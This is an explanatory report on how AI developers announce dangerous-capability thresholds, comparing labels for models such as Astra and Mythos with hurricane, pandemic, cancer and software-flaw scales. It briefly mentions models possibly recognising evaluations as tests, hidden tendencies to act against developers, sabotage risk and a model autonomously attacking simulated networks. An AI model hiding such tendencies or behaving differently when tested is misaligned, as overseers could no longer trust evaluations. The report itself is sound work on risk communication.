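### Crossed, possibly crossed, treated as crossed, or not crossed

OpenAI's announcements about Astra show that a decision can change in less than a month. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had preliminary results from the previous few days, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, after further tests, *Path to Astra* (2026) said OpenAI believed the model did meet it. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

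The first statement describes a gap in the evidence. The third is a finding, though it still depends on judgement. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards but does not forbid release, though many readers would probably expect a company to withhold a model it had just called Critical. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

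A company can also treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold without finding that it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with its stronger set of safeguards.

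The rules made this outcome likely. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the weaker safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was clearly below the thresholds, and an ambiguous result was enough to require the stronger safeguards.

In July 2025, OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

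The reasoning behind such a precaution resembles the reasoning behind insurance. Suppose that safeguards cost one unit, and that they would prevent ten units of harm if the model had really crossed the threshold. If p is the probability that it has, the safeguards are worth having when

p × 10 > 1,

or whenever p is above 10%. A company could therefore sensibly treat a model as crossed while believing that it probably has not. A reader who takes the precaution as a finding will overestimate the evidence, while a reader who dismisses it because the company "didn't find anything" will overlook a risk that was worth acting on.

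Stronger safeguards adopted as a precaution can block legitimate work, including software repair. If a company treats every new model as having crossed the threshold, the public also learns less from the label each time, because it doesn't show whether the evidence has grown stronger. The company can reduce this problem by publishing the test scores and stating what further evidence would settle whether the model has crossed the threshold.

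A finding of "not crossed" applies to only one threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

To cross the novel-weapons threshold, a model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a well-funded team trying to make a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model far below that level can still help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon, which is the subject of Anthropic's lower threshold. So "Mythos 5.2 did not cross the biology threshold" would be misleading unless it included the word "novel" and a brief explanation.

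Anthropic (2026) also revised its definition of novel weapons in May, after assessing Mythos Preview, so the two models' "not crossed" results refer to different versions of the threshold. They do not show that nothing changed between April and November.

A company may also be more or less confident that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it wanted. It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging work, although its policy did not require one for a model below the threshold.

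| Statement | What the company has concluded | Example | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | The evidence meets the definition | Astra in cybersecurity, September 2026 | The company must withhold the model |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence does not settle the question | Astra in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | The model has crossed |
| Treated as crossed | The evidence is unsettled, but safeguards should apply | Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | The company found the ability, or the warning is empty |
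| Not crossed | The evidence falls short of one definition | Mythos 5.2 on novel weapons, November 2026 | The whole domain is safe |

Reporters often lose these distinctions. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though" each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Axios' headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), turned the planning assumption into a probability and the capability into a risk. The article also reported that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate" High in biology, without mentioning that OpenAI had applied the rating as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may" be Critical, and a day later eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), said that OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI confirmed this two weeks later, but eWeek could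 not have known that it would.

These headlines exaggerated the certainty of the claim, but they all named cybersecurity, so they did not widen it to other domains. Companies can overstate certainty too. In the opening summary of its biology and cybersecurity results for Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "reaches" High in biology and chemistry. Only the detailed section explains that this was a precaution. Someone who quotes only the summary would be quoting OpenAI accurately and still giving the wrong impression.

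### One level for the whole model

Until February 2026, Anthropic used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards. A model could move to a higher level because of a single domain. Claude Opus 4 became an "ASL-3" model because of concerns about biological and similar weapons, and its cybersecurity skills played no part in the decision.

A reader who sees only "level 3" can easily take it as a measure of how dangerous, or even how intelligent, the model is overall. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that people tend to expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. If the same company announces that another model is "level 2", readers may also be falsely reassured that it is weak in every domain, including any that the company assesses without a threshold.

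A company has good reasons to use one level internally. Some safeguards protect the whole model. A thief who copies its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gets both its biology skills and its hacking skills, so the company has to protect the weights well enough for the most dangerous skill. One level is also easier for staff to follow, and a company that must reach level 3 before release has less room to argue about exceptions. GovAI notes that Anthropic's early framework and others like it became a basis for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Their simplicity may have helped.

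The same reasons do not apply to the public announcement. The company can use the highest level to decide how to guard the weights and still name the domain that caused it. OpenAI's levels are closer to this approach, because Astra can be Critical in cybersecurity, treated as High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement at the same time. Listing the level for each domain takes more words than "a level 4 model", but it helps readers avoid both mistakes.

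Anthropic's new policy replaces the single level with separate arguments for each kind of danger, because the company no longer thinks it can specify the right tests far in advance. The old numbers remain in phrases such as "ASL-3 protections", which now refer to safeguards, but a reporter could easily misread them as ratings of the model.

### Whether a capability threshold says anything about risk

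A common objection is that these thresholds measure hazard, not risk, because they don't account for who can use the model or what safeguards it has. Calling Astra "Critical" may therefore alarm people about a model that its developer has made fairly safe to use. SiliconANGLE added to the confusion by describing OpenAI's levels as ratings of a model's cybersecurity "risks".

The objection is correct about what the labels mean, so comparing them across companies is risky. OpenAI's "Critical" describes Astra's ability before safeguards, whereas Anthropic's "low" catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview took its safeguards into account. A reader who compares the two words might conclude, without good reason, that OpenAI's model is far more dangerous.

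Quantitative risk models offer a way to connect capability to harm. In a simple version, expected yearly loss from one kind of attack is

number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success.

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $4 million, so the expected annual loss is $20 million. If an AI model lets each group make four attempts and raises the success rate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $80 million. If the developer's safeguards prevent nine-tenths of that increase, the expected loss is $26 million. The safeguards reduce the added loss from $60 million to $6 million, even though the model's ability is the same.

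The calculation partly supports the objection, because it shows that a warning about capability is not an estimate of harm. But two of the four inputs depend on what the model can do, so nobody can estimate the risk without first measuring the capability. Some conclusions also don't require good estimates of every input. In the example, the unprotected model multiplies the loss by four whether there are 50 groups or 500.

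The total is much less reliable. If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be off by a factor of 16. The Frontier Model Forum similarly concludes that thresholds based on risk measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably. It considers capability thresholds easier to measure, and a better guide to risk than the amount of computing power used in training.

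Both companies now combine the approaches without reducing the result to a single number. OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios for Astra: software that exploits a flaw and spreads by itself, an attack on industrial controls, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, it asked whether the model would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in steps and uses phrases such as "very unlikely" for the chance that a model has a severe hidden tendency to act against its developers. These phrases are easier to defend than precise probabilities, but readers may interpret them differently.

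The best reply to the objection is to report capability and risk separately. OpenAI partly did this when it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and, separately, that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the second. If a company says only that the overall risk is low, outsiders can't tell whether the model is weak or the company is relying on safeguards that might fail.

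### What the law requires companies to publish

Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but some now have legal duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove information to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.

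The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore face a penalty for announcing "not crossed" when it knew its evidence suggested otherwise. A vague but honest "cannot rule out" would probably comply.

SB 53 may still leave out much of what readers want to know about a model that writes exploits. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The part of the definition on cyberattacks covers those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It may not cover an attack in which a criminal directs each step with the model's help, or a long series of smaller thefts. The law also doesn't apply to models trained with less computing power than its cut-off, however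 good they are at hacking.

The EU's code of practice explicitly covers cyber offence. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model, including the risk assessment and safeguards. The public, including hospital managers, is entitled to much less, because companies have to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive material.

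These duties have led companies to write more documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for legal compliance, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last two are not tracked domains in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with no cybersecurity threshold in one document may therefore have cybersecurity criteria in another.

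Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and indicating wherever it has redacted something. The report needs to cover only the four dangers for which the policy sets thresholds, so an analysis of cybersecurity is optional. Outside review is required only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the redactions are so extensive that readers can't judge the conclusions.

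A company may publish everything required and still not reach the people it needs to warn. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its short public account of Astra, begins with the Critical finding in cybersecurity. It gives a fair plain-language account of the threshold, explaining that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But none of the overview's seven points mentions that OpenAI was also treating Astra as High in biology and chemistry. A biosecurity official would have to open the full system card to find out, and might see no reason to, because cybersecurity is the only capability threshold the overview mentions.

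## Choose a label or scale

Once a company decides its model is dangerous in cybersecurity, it needs a short way to tell people. OpenAI used the word "Critical" for Astra, and Anthropic used to give its models numbered levels. Both fit in a headline, but a reader could take either as a rating of the whole model.

Researchers have done little to compare labels for dangerous AI models, but other fields have published danger ratings for decades. Hurricane categories, pandemic phases, cancer groups, terror alerts and software flaw scores have all misled people about what they measure. They show how particular designs go wrong, but they are the notorious cases, so they don't show that every scale fails. Officials have tried to fix all five.

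### Hurricane categories

The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale puts a hurricane in one of five categories based only on its strongest sustained wind. *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) explains that the US National Hurricane Center introduced the scale in the early 1970s using estimates of wind, air pressure and storm surge, which is seawater that a storm pushes onto land. The center later removed pressure and surge.

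Hurricane categories rate wind, which causes few hurricane deaths. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of US hurricane deaths to storm surge, 27% to rainfall and 8% to wind. Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,800 people in 2005, came ashore as a Category 3. Hurricane Sally came ashore in 2020 as a Category 2 and dropped about 30 inches of rain. In a survey afterwards, some residents said they usually evacuated only for Category 3 and above, a threshold based on wind, and many said the rain had surprised them.

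The National Hurricane Center's main fix was to warn about water separately. Since 2017 it has issued a storm surge warning when it expects life-threatening flooding from the sea, generally within 36 hours, whatever the storm's category. The center has not adopted a combined rating. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, quotes the center's spokesperson Maria Torres as saying that the various risks would be difficult to capture in one scale.

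Some researchers think a single scale can cover several hazards. Their Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings by three rules. The overall category is never lower than the highest single rating. It rises by one if two hazards share a rating of 3 or more. It reaches 6 only when two hazards are at 5, or when two are at 4 and the other is at 5. A storm rated 3 for wind, 1 for surge and 5 for rain is therefore a Category 5 overall, while Saffir-Simpson, which rates only wind, would make it a Category 3. Averaging the three ratings would also give 3 and hide the extreme rainfall.

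Mol and colleagues compared the two scales in a randomised experiment with 4,000 people from US coastal states. Participants read warnings about ten invented storms. Everyone saw the same wind speeds, surge heights and rainfall totals. One group also saw the Saffir-Simpson category, and the other saw the new overall category and the three separate ratings.

After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard. Those who saw the new scale were right 3.7 times out of ten on average, and those who saw Saffir-Simpson were right 1.3 times. Someone who answered "wind" every time would have been right twice, so the wind category gave people almost no help. Both scores are low, partly because the researchers accepted only one answer when a storm had two equally severe hazards. When they marked more generously, the average across both groups rose from 2.5 to 5, and the new scale still did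 better.

The results on evacuation were less clear. For the four storms that the new scale rated at least two categories higher, people who saw it were slightly more willing to leave (4.3 against 4.1 on a five-point scale). For the two storms that both scales rated the same, they were less willing (2.7 against 3.1), although the researchers had predicted no difference. Mol and colleagues suggest that an eight-foot surge sounds frightening until someone labels it "only" a Category 2. The label may have corrected an exaggerated fear or falsely reassured people. The experiment can't show which, and it measured intentions, not actual evacuations.

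Some of the experimenters helped design the new scale, but they registered their predictions in advance and reported the one that failed. A more serious limitation is that the new scale both added separate ratings and changed the overall number. The separate ratings probably explain most of the improvement in naming the main hazard, because nobody can tell from an overall 5 whether to expect wind or water. If so, the National Hurricane Center could get much of the benefit without a combined category.

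### Pandemic phases

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used six numbered phases to describe the spread of a new influenza virus. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions but did not require the disease to be severe.

WHO declared Phase 6 for H1N1 swine flu on 11 June 2009. Most people who caught the virus did not need hospital treatment, and critics accused WHO of vastly overstating the danger. Some suspected it of trying to enrich vaccine manufacturers, because the declaration would trigger some of their advance contracts. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review of the response by a committee of outside experts, found no evidence of commercial influence.

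The committee did blame WHO for some of the confusion. WHO had described pandemics in one online document as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which contradicted its own definition. It then changed some of its online documents without explanation, and people suspected it was quietly changing the definition. The committee worked from documents and testimony, so its report is good evidence that WHO gave a mixed message, but it doesn't show how many people misunderstood.

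A severity rating would have been hard to get right in the first months of the 2009 flu pandemic. In an early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of the 58 died. That August, a US advisory council described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, which turned out to be several times too high. WHO might therefore have announced a severe pandemic and had to lower the rating later.

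The committee recommended keeping spread as the definition of a pandemic and measuring severity separately, stating how uncertain each estimate was. It also wanted numerical definitions for words such as "mild" and "severe", so that different observers would use them the same way. It proposed cutting the phases to perhaps three, because WHO had "more stages than differentiated responses". If people would do the same thing at Phase 4 and Phase 5, separating the two only adds worry.

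WHO followed this advice only partly at first. It revised the phases to describe the spread of a virus while "taking account of the disease it causes" (WHO, 2013), which put severity into the same scale as spread. In 2017 it produced a separate measure. Countries now assess four indicators: how easily the virus spreads, how serious the illness is, how many people fall ill or die, and how much strain it puts on health care (WHO, *Frequently asked questions on PISA*). The thresholds for each category come from data on previous years (WHO, *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)*). Countries also use the method in ordinary flu seasons so that officials can practise before the next pandemic.

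### Cancer groups

WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is "carcinogenic", Group 2A "probably carcinogenic" and Group 2B "possibly carcinogenic". WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that the groups do not measure how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure. Something that rarely causes cancer can therefore be in the same group as something that often does, if the evidence for both is convincing.

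In October 2015 IARC announced that it had put red meat in Group 2A, according to PAHO's *IARC evaluates consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015). It put processed meat in Group 1, alongside tobacco. The *Daily Mail* had already told readers that bacon and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) rated that claim inaccurate, because the evidence that processed meat and smoking cause cancer is similarly strong but the risks are very different.

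IARC's experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. For someone whose lifetime risk would otherwise be 5%, that means

5% × 1.18 = 5.9%,

or about one extra case among every 110 people who eat that much. Smoking, by contrast, multiplies the risk of lung cancer by roughly 15 to 30.

Reporters can also make something sound more or less dangerous by choosing which other members of its group to mention. In 2011, IARC put radio waves from mobile phones in Group 2B. The website Understanding Uncertainty pointed out that phones sound dangerous when listed with exhaust fumes and the pesticide DDT, but harmless when listed with coffee and talcum powder. Reporters have a similar choice when an AI company puts its model in the same "level 4" as another model.

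Freudenstein and colleagues used the phone classification to test whether better wording helps. They gave people a short text about mobile phones, written either as a hazard identification (can this cause harm?) or as a risk assessment (how much harm is likely?). Most readers of either version took it for a risk assessment. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 report for the European Food Safety Authority, suggests several reasons, including that the word "risk" often appeared in the hazard version and that readers may assume something potentially harmful is a danger to them regardless of exposure. Even among people working in the food industry, fewer than a third in one study could correctly define hazard and risk before a training course.

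A second experiment is closer to announcing that an AI model is dangerous in one domain. *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception* (Freudenstein et al., 2023) gave 629 people one of three texts about IARC's phone classification. The first was an excerpt from IARC's press release, which could suggest that all sources of radio waves might cause cancer. The second added an explanation that the possible risk concerned only mobile phones. The third was a rewrite that specified phones throughout.

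Limiting the warning to phones made no detectable difference. All three groups rated every source as riskier after reading, including phone masts and power lines. No group read something unrelated, so part of the rise may have come from asking people the same questions twice. Still, a developer can't assume that adding "only in cybersecurity" will stop readers from worrying about a model's other abilities.

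Participants who believed strongly that risk carries over from one source of electromagnetic fields to another rated almost all the sources as riskier. *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, from Australia's radiation safety agency (ARPANSA), concludes that weaker belief in this carry-over reduces perceived risk. That may be right, but the researchers measured the belief and did not vary it experimentally. People who already feared radiation may instead have been more inclined to generalise.

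IARC tried to reduce the confusion by replacing "carcinogenic risks" with "carcinogenic hazards" in the title of its series of evaluations, a change recorded in its *Preamble* (2019). The new title is more accurate, but few members of the public read it, and the experiments suggest that many readers would not notice the difference. Five years later, Wiedemann and Croft were still looking for better ways to present the phone classification in *How to improve IARC's RF‐EMF cancer hazard communication* (2024).

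### Terror alert colours

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of a terrorist attack, from green (low) to red (severe). People who heard that the level had risen from yellow to orange learned that the government was more worried, but not what kind of attack it feared, where it might happen, or what they should do.

In February 2003 the government raised the level to orange, and officials advised households to keep duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Shops in some cities sold out of these supplies. The national level never fell below yellow, so the public never saw the bottom two colours used and had no normal level to compare with.

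The colour alerts could be limited to particular places and industries. In August 2004 the government raised the level only for financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, which gave those firms information they could act on. But most announcements covered the whole country. In 2009 a government task force found that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst lacked confidence in it. This finding was based on expert judgement rather than an experiment. The colours' main fault was that they conveyed too little information for people to misread them in any one way.

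The Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with written alerts in April 2011. Each alert was to describe the threat, the places or industries at risk, and the steps people could take, and to expire on a fixed date. The department then issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added "bulletins" for threats too general to meet the standard for an alert. A company that commits to publishing only specific warnings may likewise have no way to warn people when its tests neither demonstrate a danger nor rule one out.

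### Software flaw scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains it and calls scores of 7 or more "high" and scores of 9 or more "critical". For most flaws, the basic score in version 3.1 is

impact + exploitability,

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Impact is how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw. Exploitability is how easy an attack would be, for example whether the attacker needs a password.

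A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a computer, with no password and no mistake by the user, has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, so it scores 9.8. If the attacker must already have access to the computer, exploitability falls to 2.52 and the score to 8.4. Neither score depends on whether any criminal is interested in the flaw.

Many organisations nevertheless fix flaws in order of their scores, as if a high score meant an attack was likely. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high ones within 30, whether or not anyone was exploiting them.

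Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported the security company VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, of which attackers had exploited about 1.4%. That is about 1,400 in every 100,000. If 40,000 of those were high or critical, and every exploited flaw was among them, then

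1,400 ÷ 40,000 = 3.5%

of the high and critical flaws would have come under attack. A security team that took "critical" to mean "under attack" would be wrong at least 96 times in 100.

The small percentage is not reassuring. VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody has noticed, and criminals may still exploit flaws that are now only weeks old. The share has also stayed near 1.4% while the total number of flaws has more than doubled in a year, so the number of exploited flaws has probably about doubled too.

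Most of the fixes have added other measures instead of changing the score. FIRST also publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In 2021 CISA began listing the flaws that attackers are known to be using, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. CVSS version 4, which FIRST released in 2023, uses the name CVSS-B for a score that ignores threats and local conditions. Security teams can now look up how severe a flaw is, how likely an attack is and whether attacks have begun, but they have to know that these are three different questions.

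The same confusion could arise with AI, where companies could easily repeat each of these five mistakes:

| Scale | What it rates | What people take it for | Similar mistake about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffir-Simpson | Wind | Total danger from a storm | Treating a cybersecurity rating as a rating of the whole model |
| WHO phases, 2009 | Spread | Severity | Taking a wide release as a sign of how powerful the model is |
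| IARC groups | Strength of evidence | Size of risk | Taking a well-proven ability for a catastrophic one |
| Terror colours | General level of threat | No clear meaning | Announcing a "level 4 model" without naming the domain |
| CVSS | Severity of a flaw | Likelihood of attack | Reading a capability rating as a forecast of attacks |

### One level or one rating per domain

A single level is useful because it fits in a headline and a regulator can attach a rule to it. If a company publishes only separate ratings, reporters may invent an overall ranking, probably with less care. People also seem to act on a familiar number, as the residents who waited for a Category 3 did.

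But a single level loses most of the information. Suppose a company rates its models from 1 to 5 in four domains and publishes only the highest rating. Of the 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations, the number that come out as "level 4" is

4⁴ − 3⁴ = 256 − 81 = 175.

One of the 175 is a model at level 4 in cybersecurity and level 1 in everything else, and another is a model at level 4 in all four domains. Kelly and colleagues found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, and readers who do will probably picture something closer to the second model. Averaging is worse for safety, because the first model would average 1.75, which sounds harmless.

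Separate ratings avoid this problem, and the hurricane experiment is the best evidence that they help people identify the main danger. But low ratings can reassure people, as the Category 2 rating for surge may have done. A company with weak tests could publish low ratings that readers would take to mean its model is safe. Separate ratings can also miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities, such as hacking and long-term planning. The hurricane scale adds a category when two hazards are equally severe, but a company would have little evidence for such a rule for AI.

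On balance, a company should publish one rating per domain, with the most dangerous domain first, and no overall level.

### Words or digits

Digits are short, need no translation, and have an obvious order. But people may read too much into them. Mol and colleagues note that most people wrongly think a hurricane's potential for damage rises in equal steps from one category to the next. Digits also invite comparisons between domains, although a 3 in cybersecurity and a 3 in biology may describe quite different dangers. And a scale's top level can become too low. Wehner and Kossin consider adding a Category 6 for hurricanes because climate change is strengthening the most intense storms, and AI models are improving much faster than storms are strengthening.

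Words have the opposite weakness, because they already have everyday meanings. "Pandemic" sounded deadly however WHO defined it, and "Critical" sounds urgent even when few people can use the model. The 2011 WHO committee proposed a numerical definition for each word, which helps experts use the words consistently but does little for readers who never see the definitions.

A company can avoid much of this by describing the ability itself. "Can write working exploits for widely used software" takes more space than "Critical" or "4", but its everyday meaning is close to its technical one. A few standard phrases, such as "found", "inconclusive" and "not tested", are enough to describe the state of the evidence. However, readers can't easily compare models or quickly see that one has become more dangerous. Regulators who need to make these comparisons could use a numerical scale in their own documents.

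Whether it chooses a label or a scale, a company should have no more levels than it has different responses. If a model gets the same safeguards at levels 2 and 3, nobody outside the company needs to know which of the two the model has reached.

### Whether to show untested domains

Leaving out untested domains keeps a label short and avoids putting alarming words next to a model for no reason. Even a blank row for biological weapons might make readers think of them, much as a mention of DDT made phones sound more dangerous. The list of things a company hasn't tested also has no natural end.

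When an overview leaves out a domain, readers can't tell whether the model is safe in it. OpenAI's short overview of Astra, for example, left out the biology rating. IARC has a category for missing evidence, Group 3, "not classifiable". This at least shows that someone checked, although readers might well take it to mean "safe".

A fixed list would solve the problem of where to stop. The EU's code of practice already has four risks that companies must always assess. Using those four for every model would prevent a company from dropping a domain when the results were embarrassing. It would also make a biology row routine, so readers would be less likely to take it as a hint. The rows should also distinguish "not tested" from "tested, inconclusive".

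### A sample label

A developer could label the exploit-writing model described earlier as follows. The findings outside cybersecurity are invented.

| Example model, version 1, tested November 2026 | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Dangerous capability found: can find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits | Exploits worked on test copies of the software. Attacks on whole networks not tested |
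| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Inconclusive | Mixed results on written questions about biology and chemistry. No laboratory trials, and no radiological or nuclear tests |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Not tested | Tests due in January 2027 |
| Loss of human control | Below the company's threshold | Simulated tasks only. The model may have recognised some of them as tests |
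| Who can use it | 40 organisations that maintain software | Public access not planned before the next label |

The label has no overall level, numerical ratings or colours. It separates the finding from the evidence for it, a distinction newspapers missed when they reported on processed meat. It is dated because the next version of the model may be different.

The label also separates capability from risk. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* distinguishes three questions about a possible danger: whether a hazard exists, how high the risk is, and whether the protection is good enough. The first four rows address the first question for each domain, and the last row gives one fact relevant to the other two. The developer does not forecast attacks because it has no good estimate.

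Nobody has tested a label like this on readers. The hurricane experiment used digits for both groups, so it did not test whether a description of the ability works better than a number. The benefit it found from separate ratings may also not carry over to AI. People know that wind and water are different, but they may think of an AI's skills as one intelligence and read "inconclusive" in biology as "probably dangerous there too".

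None of the five scales provides a test of how readers interpret a "not tested" row either. Some readers might see it as an honest admission of a gap, and others as a sign that the company is hiding something or that there is nothing to find. The "below the company's threshold" row may be the most likely to mislead, because it is the only one that sounds like good news.

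## Write the claim

Besides a label for the dangerous ability, readers need to know how it was tested and how much the result proves. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a short post from April 2026, is a good example for developers to follow. The institute is a UK government body that tests advanced models, so it had no product to sell. Within days, journalists and ministers had described its few results in very different ways, and their accounts show which parts of a careful claim people keep when they repeat it.

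### A model text

One of the institute's two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. On the hardest challenges, which the institute calls expert level, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Each challenge tests only a few skills, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many computers. So the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

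The paper reported the test conditions alongside these results. The model was "explicitly directed" to attack, so the test measured its capability and not its propensity. It was also given access to the network, so it did not have to get in from outside.

The institute was also careful about what it concluded from a failure. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial part, so the institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. This caution was sensible, since a stronger version of the model later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

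The institute concluded that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". "At least" makes this a minimum, and the adjectives limit the claim to the kind of target the institute had tested. The simulations had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It ended with advice to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs.

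The institute did not publish the number of expert challenges, the number of attempts at Cooling Tower, the price of an attack or the version of the model. So readers can't tell how precise the 73% is, or whether the failure at Cooling Tower came after two attempts or twenty.

### Opposite conclusions from one report

In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, on the technology site DIGIT, Quinn wrote that Mythos was powerful on isolated tasks but struggled more with long attacks. UC Today, by contrast, reported that the model was not dramatically better than its rivals on isolated tasks and that the long attack was the more significant result.

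The two writers made different comparisons. Quinn seems to have judged three successes in ten against a perfect score, which makes them look poor. They look impressive next to rival models that never finished. UC Today's reading is closer to the institute's summary, which reported "continued improvement" on the challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. But UC Today's example was the second-easiest level, where several models score around 85%. The 73% at expert level might have looked less ordinary.

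The headlines ranged from alarm to practical advice. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, though the institute did not use the word in its post. The word fairly describes one result, since no model had finished The Last Ones before, but the quotation marks make it look like the government's verdict on the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* leads with the advice, and a reader who saw only that headline might not realise that the institute had found anything new. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* includes the limit on the finding, which is that the networks were weakly defended.

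On 15 April, the government ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They did not mention that the simulated network had no defenders, which limits the finding. They also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, without explaining what was doubling. They probably meant the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

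The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* supplied the missing conditions. It quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who compared Mythos to a footballer who is brilliant at scoring against teams with no goalkeeper but has yet to face a great goalkeeper. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the footballer instead scores against the world's worst goalkeeper, which makes the test sound slightly harder than it was.

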